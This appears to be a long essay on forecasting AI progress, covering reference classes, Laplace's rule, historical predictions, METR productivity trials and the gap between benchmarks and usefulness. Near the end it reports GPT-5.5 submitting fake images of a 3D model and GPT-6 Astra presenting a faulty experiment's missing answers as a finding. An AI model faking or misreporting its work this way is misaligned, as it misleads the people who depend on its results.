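No AI system has ever organized a wedding, so forecasters have no trend line to extend. They can instead ask how often similar things have happened. They call the similar cases a reference class, and the method reference-class forecasting, or taking the outside view. If 20 of the last 100 comparable building projects finished on time, a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the next one will, then adjusts for anything unusual about it.

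The method suits geopolitical forecasting, where questions are often about whether a president will lose office, or one country will invade another, within the next few months. There are plenty of comparable past cases, and in most short periods nothing dramatic happens, so a forecaster who starts from a low rate and moves away from it only for strong evidence will usually be right. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions of this kind.

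Every event belongs to many classes. In 2022, someone forecasting whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 could have compared that feat with other breakthroughs that people had hoped for within three years, most of which had failed to arrive in time. The forecaster could also have compared it with contests between machines and talented people, such as chess and Go, which machines had eventually won, or with other tests for language models, whose scores were rising fast. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference-class problem, and no formula solves it. A narrow class has too few cases to count, and broadening it adds cases that may not be similar enough.

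### When to start counting

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something from its record alone. Suppose people have tried to do something for *n* years without success. Each year has the same unknown chance of success, and before the first attempt every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of *k* more years of failure is then (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so the chance of a first success within those *k* years is

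k / (n + k + 1)

For the Olympiad question in 2022, *k* is 3. Someone who counts from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 has 66 years of failure and gets 3/70, or 4%. Someone who thinks serious attempts at anything like this began only five years earlier gets 3/9, or 33%. They use the same formula and agree about what AI could do in 2022, but disagree about which years count as attempts. When AI won gold, the second forecast would have scored about three bits better.

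Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is a worse problem than the start date. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of it by the end of 2036. But someone who used the rule at the Dartmouth conference would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%.

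Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build, and on past developments that transformed work and society. He favored something between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1/*m*, his preferred version of the rule becomes

k / (n + k + m − 1)

With *m* = 2, this is Laplace's rule. With *m* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%. The start date then makes almost no difference, since counting from 2000 instead of 1956 gives 5%.

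The long record of failure lowers the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because a person who expected the job to take centuries learns little from 64 years without success. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance much below 5% on these grounds must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

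Davidson also tried defining an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions put many attempts in the years before 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-year chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
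| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the methods and settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and said other people would get different answers. He also deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI had come to its goal. The 8% is therefore a starting point for a forecast, and quoting it as a complete forecast would leave out everything language models had shown they could do.

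### The promises of the 1960s

Skeptics most often cite the failed promises of AI's founders. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Both predictions were far too early, though Muehlhauser found that Simon's is less extravagant in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face.

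The people who made public predictions about AI before 1980 were more optimistic than their colleagues. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later still. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, counts six public predictions from before 1980, all of which gave less than 30 years. People with a striking view are more likely to publish it. Another AI Impacts comparison suggests that surveys typically give dates about a decade later than public statements do.

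The survey supports the skeptics' case less strongly than the famous quotations do, but it still supports it. About 59% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2022 and were wrong, so a forecaster who discounts confident predictions of AGI can cite a real record of failed ones.

Whether the failures of early AI systems are good evidence about later ones depends on why the early ones failed. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the day could not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges this critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote as if the critique applied to all digital computers, but its actual target was programs that follow explicit, hand-written rules. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component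 has a simple, easily described function. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well. The failures of rule-following programs are weak evidence about such machines, yet a reference class called "AI promises" includes both.

By 2006, the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, expert opinion had changed a great deal. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll taken at a meeting that many leading AI researchers attended. Asked when machines would at the earliest simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 people who answered said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. That is a very high bar, but most of the 1972 group had expected adult-level intelligence within 50 years, while 82% of the 2006 group expected nothing comparable in that time. Müller and Bostrom's own survey in 2012 and 2013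 set a lower bar, machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median date its 170 respondents gave for a 50% chance of reaching that level was 2040.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

People usually cite Armstrong and Sotala's collection of 95 dated predictions as evidence that nobody can forecast AI. One of its best-known findings, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, is wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found no column in their spreadsheet that recorded whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong reclassified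 the predictions.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working directly on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group is very small, but the groups no longer look alike. The old joke that AI is always about 20 years away fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than it fits other AI researchers. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

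*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* also compared the 15 already-failed predictions with the rest. The two groups looked similar, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that the newer predictions probably shared the same flaws. AI Impacts points out that this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. Someone looking back in 2011, with no AI yet, would find six failures: all three predictions from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of those failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set. Failed predictions are shorter than average because short ones come due first. If the failures in a real collection look like the rest, the newer predictions have probably changed.

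Predictions made before and after 2000 give very similar waiting times for AI, which suggests that forecasters were not responding much to events. Giving the same waiting time can be reasonable for a while. Someone who believes that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes this, will always give a median of about 23 years. But that belief is harder to defend after several decades of new evidence.

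A rival joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, fits the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and age has almost no correlation with the predicted waiting time in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the cleaned-up version of the collection.

### Computing power and the brain

Muehlhauser's collection contains only three predictions of human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. All three projected when growing computing power would match an estimate of the human brain's. This comparison treats the brain as the only past case of general intelligence whose computing needs can be estimated.

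Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed forecast of AI based on biological comparisons. Cotra used several of them to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. One comparison was the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. Another was all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems, which is more than a trillion times larger. Cotra's median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Choosing a biological comparison is also a reference-class problem, because the choice can shift the forecast by decades.

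Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because brains and machines use computation so differently. Armstrong and Sotala had already made a related criticism of earlier forecasts. They argued that progress is fairly predictable when it comes from steady work and money, which they call grind, but not when it needs a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts based on computing power assume that the rest is grind, and few forecasters had argued for that assumption.

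Computing power still has one big advantage over failed promises as a basis for forecasting: it is measured, so forecasts based on it change as new data arrive. But it can produce overconfident forecasts if the reference class is too broad. Kurzweil put biological evolution, technology and computing into a single accelerating series, which makes fast progress look almost like a law of nature.

### Why did superforecasters start so low?

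In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI winning Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, about a quarter of the probability that domain experts gave it. A plausible explanation is that the superforecasters treated AI milestones like coups and invasions, which seldom happen on schedule, while the experts thought first of recent results in their own field. The superforecasters' estimate is fairly close to the 4% that Laplace's rule gives when counting from 1956.

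This is conjecture, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports the probabilities without the reasoning behind them. Someone could reach a number near 2% in many ways, such as by judging the problems too hard or by not having heard of the latest models. The one participant known to have cited Steinhardt's contest was also using a reference class, past forecasts of AI benchmarks, and it pointed toward faster progress.

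The explanation also has to fit the climate questions, on which the same superforecasters expected too much change. They might have used a conservative reference class for AI and an optimistic one for climate technology, but then we would need to explain why they chose differently. A proper test would be to count how many of the written rationales start from a historical rate, and check whether the forecasters who wrote them gave lower odds than others in the same group.

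A skeptic's own account comes closer to direct evidence, though he was a journalist. In 2015, Dylan Matthews criticized the effective altruism movement in Vox for its interest in the dangers of advanced AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews traces this mistake to two habits. The first was a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. Self-driving cars seemed a respectable subject because they were already being tested on roads, but machines that could outsmart people did not. The second was trust in institutions. He thought that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it.

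Both habits judge a claim by what it is grouped with, without examining the claim itself. Matthews wrote the account eleven years later, knowing the outcome, and now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He also now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI early, a new reference class he picked after seeing who was right. As a reason for caution, he mentions that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, got some predictions badly wrong.

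### When direct evidence should win

The case for using the conservative reference class is stronger than its record on AI benchmarks suggests. A base rate protects a forecaster from arguments that sound good but turn out to be wrong. People working in a field nearly always have reasons to think that this time is different, and in the 1960s the people working on AI included some of the best scientists alive. Looking back, Muehlhauser was not sure he would have seen through the optimism at the time.

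A base rate is most useful when little else is known. Once there are several years of measurements of the quantity being forecast, its own past is a closer comparison than other people's broken promises. The measurements should move a forecaster more when they are stronger evidence, for example when they are ten times as likely if AI is about to win gold as if it is not.

| Starting point | After evidence 10 times as likely | After evidence 100 times as likely |
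|---|---|---|
| 4% (counting from 1956) | 31% | 82% |
| 33% (counting five years) | 83% | 98% |

With the weaker evidence, the choice of reference class still determines whether a forecaster thinks success is likely. With the stronger evidence, both forecasters expect a gold medal, and their earlier disagreement about start dates matters much less.

Forecasters in the tournament had a clear trend to use for MMLU and Minerva's result for MATH, so their low forecasts on those questions are hard to excuse by appealing to past AI promises. For the Olympiad question, however, they had to rely on some reference class. If they made a mistake there, it was settling on a single class. Averaging the 4% and the 33% would have given about 19%, which would have better reflected the uncertainty of a forecaster who couldn't say which years should count.

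### Capabilities and their effects

Some of the dispute over AI's pace comes from people applying sensible comparisons to the wrong question. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products that use them, and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect each to move at its own speed. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is a product, and persuading law firms to use the tool is a third, slower step.

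When factories adopted electricity, many first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came later, when they reorganized the work. According to an IMF magazine article (2025), AI will probably need new kinds of organization too, and its contribution to productivity so far has been modest.

The spread of electricity is a good comparison for forecasting productivity or employment but a poor one for forecasting test scores, because a model can get better at mathematics without waiting for any company to reorganize. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and people and organizations to set the pace of social change. They also see technical limits, with AI improving much faster on tasks that a computer can check than on open-ended ones. But anyone who expected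 slow progress on benchmarks because electricity spread slowly misapplied the comparison.

Critics doubt that the comparison works even for social effects. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that earlier machines replaced muscle while AI would replace thinking. It also cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions, which sounds very close to AGI. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labor market in 2035 but rejects the comparison. The main question is whether AI will speed up its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI system might redesign a factory, which electric motors could not do, and past rates of adoption would then underestimate how fast AI spreads. Laws, liability and customers' trust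 would still take time to change, even if AI planned the redesign.

Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the date for full automation of labor was 2116. They attribute the gap to the time needed for deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. This makes the gap better evidence that these answers are unstable than of how long adoption takes.

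Even well-chosen past cases give only a rough idea of a technology's social effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had thought imminent had not happened. Such effects depend on how people respond to a technology as well as on what it can do.

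Medicine needs both kinds of forecast. The best guide to how many promising drugs AI will design by 2030 is how quickly AI has been improving at chemistry and biology. To forecast how many of those drugs patients will be able to take by then, it is best to look at how long clinical trials have lasted, which is usually years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could make those trials faster. If they did, past trials would also be the wrong cases for comparison.

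## Taking test scores for practical usefulness

Clinical trials are one of several reasons AI can do well on a test years before it changes the corresponding job. Skeptics often give good test results too little weight, while optimists more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a system that passes a test will soon do the job.

At least five obstacles lie between the two:

- Jobs consist of long chains of steps, and an early error can spoil everything after it. Most tests score short, separate problems.
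- Workers rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a strange piece of code must stay as it is.
- Someone has to check the work, which can take nearly as long as doing it.
- Laws and professional rules may require a person to approve the result or accept liability for it.
- Organizations have to buy the system, connect it to their own software and change how people work.

Better models help with the first three obstacles, but the last two can delay even a perfect system.

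Simple arithmetic shows why a system that often succeeds can still waste time. Suppose a person needs *T* minutes to do a task alone. With AI, the person first spends *c* minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. The result is usable with probability *p*, and otherwise the person starts again from scratch. The average time with AI is

c + (1 − p)T

which is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *pT*. The table uses 30 minutes for *c*.

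| | Time alone | With AI that succeeds 40% of the time | With AI that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on familiar code | 60 minutes | 66 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Newcomer to the same code | 180 minutes | 138 minutes | 48 minutes |

The weaker system saves the newcomer 42 minutes but slows the expert down by six. The expert breaks even when the AI succeeds half the time, so a modest gain in reliability around that point turns a tool that slows the expert down into one that saves time.

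### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested how much AI helps programmers who know their code very well. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

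The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI, and then a random draw with even odds decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks and reported how long each took, including any revisions after another developer's review. Because they had defined the tasks before the draw, splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code could not make AI look more useful.

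Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. These forecasters had a detailed description of the study and could earn money for accurate predictions.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
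| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its exact size is uncertain, but all the forecasts were far outside that range. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed, and their view barely changed after they had done the work.

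The experts had some basis for their optimism. In an earlier experiment, AI cut the time programmers needed to build a simple web server by 56%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a reduction of about 21% among 96 Google engineers on a more complex task. The experts' forecasts fall about midway between the two results. But both experiments used assigned tasks, and Paradis and colleagues warned that their result might not apply more broadly.

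Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was excessive optimism, which may have led developers to use AI when it didn't help. The others were the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output and unwritten context that the AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best, as the arithmetic above suggests. However, 16 developers are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

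The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025. People starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might have worked much faster with it. But the forecasters knew they were predicting results for experts on mature projects, and they still expected AI to save a lot of time.

### Later evidence from METR

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

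METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the overall speedup at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. AI had probably become more helpful since the first trial, but the experiment can't show by how much.

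Saving time on a task also differs from producing more value. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that people use AI mainly where they expect it to help, and sometimes on extra tasks they would otherwise skip. If AI makes half of someone's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 55% as long, which is a speedup of about 1.8 times.

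Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the value of their work with AI was 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on how METR worded the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown, though in a different group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or the trial may have made them too cautious.

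METR also tested whether software maintainers would accept code that passes a benchmark. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

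OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found tests that rejected correct code. The maintainers' review found that the tests also passed code the maintainers would reject. The score can therefore underestimate what a model can do and still overestimate how much of its work people would accept. METR doesn't treat the maintainers' rejections as evidence of a lasting limit, because the models, unlike human programmers, had only one attempt and no feedback.

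### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicts both test scores and practical effects, so it is a useful check on whether optimists confused the two. In February 2026 AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. If the scenario allowed six months for a change that took nine, the multiplier would be 6/9, or 0.67.

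The overall result was about 0.65. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those periods by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves these events to the period from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The average hides large differences between the categories. Some of the figures below come from comments that two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, left on the blog Second Thoughts.

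| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Programming time horizon at 80% success | 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve used |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | About $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted |
| Valuation of the leading company | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5%, against 85% predicted |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace |
| Speedup of AI research from AI | 0.17 |

There are two time-horizon figures because AI Futures Project originally published a graph with a mistaken curve, which it disclosed rose faster than its own model implied. METR's measurements were slightly ahead of a central curve from the model (1.04) but well behind the published curve (0.66). The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but the 0.66 figure should stay on the record even though the curve was a mistake, because it better tests what readers were told to expect.

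The lowest score, 0.17, is for uplift, or how much faster people work with AI than without it. This is the category closest to practical usefulness, but its score can be low even if uplift grew as much as predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters thought AI was already making research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.6 times a year later. They then decide that the true figure rose from 1.05 to 1.35. That is the predicted rise of 0.30, but measured from their original starting point of 1.3, uplift rose by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain.

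Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that uplift had grown at about the expected rate but from a lower level, and Lifland confirmed that the calculation used the original starting estimate. The 0.17 therefore shows that the authors had overestimated how useful AI already was, not that AI's contribution grew only a sixth as fast as predicted. METR's experts made a similar mistake the same spring.

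The choice of average also affects the result. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged the categories instead of the individual predictions. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 0.75, and their median was 0.84.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were also on pace, including one about the gap between good demonstrations and useful products. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would look impressive in selected examples but be unreliable in practice, and that assistants for everyday tasks would struggle to attract users.

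*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, with a working figure of about 75%. This doesn't show that events had sped up since February, because the update dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and graded publicly available AI separately from the companies' internal AI. The largest numerical miss was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey it used. The update also found that the scenario was wrong about China in mid-2026, since the Chinese government had apparently not combined the country's AI projects.

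### Wrong in kind or only in date

A forecaster who misunderstands what a job requires would still be wrong if they had predicted a later date. Four well-known predictions by optimists show both this misunderstanding and bad timing.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI later matched radiologists at detecting some conditions on scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is a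 fair defense of his forecast about reading scans, but his career advice was wrong about more than timing, because it treated one task as the whole job.

Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla would achieve complete autonomy in about two years, and in 2019 that it would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first small robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless taxis since 2020, so Musk's basic prediction was wrong mainly about timing. But Tesla's 2016 announcement that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving was wrong about more than timing, because Musk later acknowledged that many of them would need a new computer.

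Self-driving is a clear case of the need for reliability delaying a product. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles has a 97% chance of completing a 30-mile demonstration without one, so a short demonstration can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of matching that rate, a company's cars would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death.

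In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and thought it strikingly plausible that by 2027 it could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The first prediction came true on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not across ordinary jobs. The deadline for the second is still a year away. He also suggested that businesses might make little use of intermediate systems, which would be a nuisance to integrate, until AI could join a company much as a remote employee does. If he is right, slow adoption today is weak evidence about how widely businesses will use AI later.

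Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high. He extrapolated from growth at the time and suggested that one large technology company could be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Second Thoughts put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion that spring. He seems to have misjudged the timing. He was wrong about more than timing when he expected openly available models to fade, because they have stayed within months of the best private ones.

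In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October 2026 securities filing. That is a year after the end of Amodei's first range, although he had said in October 2025 that Anthropic had already reached 90%. At Anthropic, then, his 90% prediction came true at most a year late.

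His 90% prediction was much further off as a forecast about all code. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, so AI's total share was higher, but it was almost certainly far below 90%.

People can also have a large role even when AI writes most of the code. Amodei said in the same 2025 interview that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions, so treating 90% of the code as 90% of the job would repeat Hinton's mistake. According to the filing, daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level, but that doesn't mean each engineer was 45 times as useful.

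Anthropic has also forecast powerful AI by early 2027, a much bigger claim than a forecast about code. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI. It also credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all.

### What optimists underestimated

People who expected fast progress overestimated some things but underestimated revenue. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, the median forecast for AI company revenue was about half the actual figure. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue for the year, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reported a few months after the February grading that the leading companies had moved further ahead of the scenario.

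Programming tools have spread especially fast. By September 2025, Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on AI coding has risen sharply. These tools avoid several of the usual obstacles because a programmer can start using one without waiting for a regulator to approve it or an office to reorganize, and can often check the output by running it.

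Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers are paying. But businesses can spend a lot on a tool before they know what it is worth. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of employees' AI use, after both learned that heavier use didn't guarantee more output.

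Second Thoughts points out that AI revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores seem to imply. Optimists could therefore have underestimated how much people would pay for AI and still overestimated how much of people's work it could take over.

### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

AI has become much more useful in 2026, but benchmark scores have also risen, so the gap between scores and usefulness hasn't necessarily closed. The best way to find out is to give AI complete pieces of paid work and have people judge the results.

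The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched the index in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that the best system in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 16.1%.

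Success at freelance work rose by 2.0 logits in about eight months, from a very low starting point. Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose by about the same amount over all of 2025. In logits, then, success at freelance work has been growing at least as fast as scores on an ordinary benchmark.

Part of the gain came from the setup. The newer systems used a second AI agent to inspect the work and send it back for corrections, and Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the projects, but would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Forecasters shouldn't attribute the whole rise to better models, though the source of the gain doesn't matter to a client who only wants the work done.

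Checking AI's work still takes a lot of time. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI reviewers, the reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself. Until AI can reliably inspect such work, people will have to, and the time they spend reduces whatever the AI saves.

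In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work done by Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But a person would have had to correct or reject every result, so the score doesn't mean Epoch AI could hand over 65% of its work.

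One failure is directly relevant to Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI researchers. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, where a careful researcher would have noticed the faulty setup.

Still, Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The removal also affects how to read the November update, in which no model met the employee standard. If the researchers keep removing those tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining tasks will always make it look as though AI can't do the work.

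The evidence of a narrower gap is stronger in programming. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long the work of 41 engineers on OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. By their estimates, on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, the engineers completed work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The same doubt applies to the large gains in METR's survey, but all the evidence together is hard to explain without a real improvement since the 2025 trial.

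Repeating METR's review by maintainers with current models would help, because the newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. If maintainers now accepted nearly all the AI fixes that pass the tests, the gap would have closed for small repairs to existing software, though a programmer's job includes much more than that.

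## Missing changes in how AI systems are built

AI tools helped programmers more in 2026 than in METR's first trial partly because companies had changed how they trained and ran their models, as well as making them bigger. Many skeptical forecasters did not allow for such changes. They estimated how far one method could go and treated that estimate as a forecast for the whole field.

That method was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Until 2024 most of the visible progress came from larger pretraining runs, and skeptics had good reasons to think these would stop producing worthwhile gains. Good text is finite, and each further improvement in prediction takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

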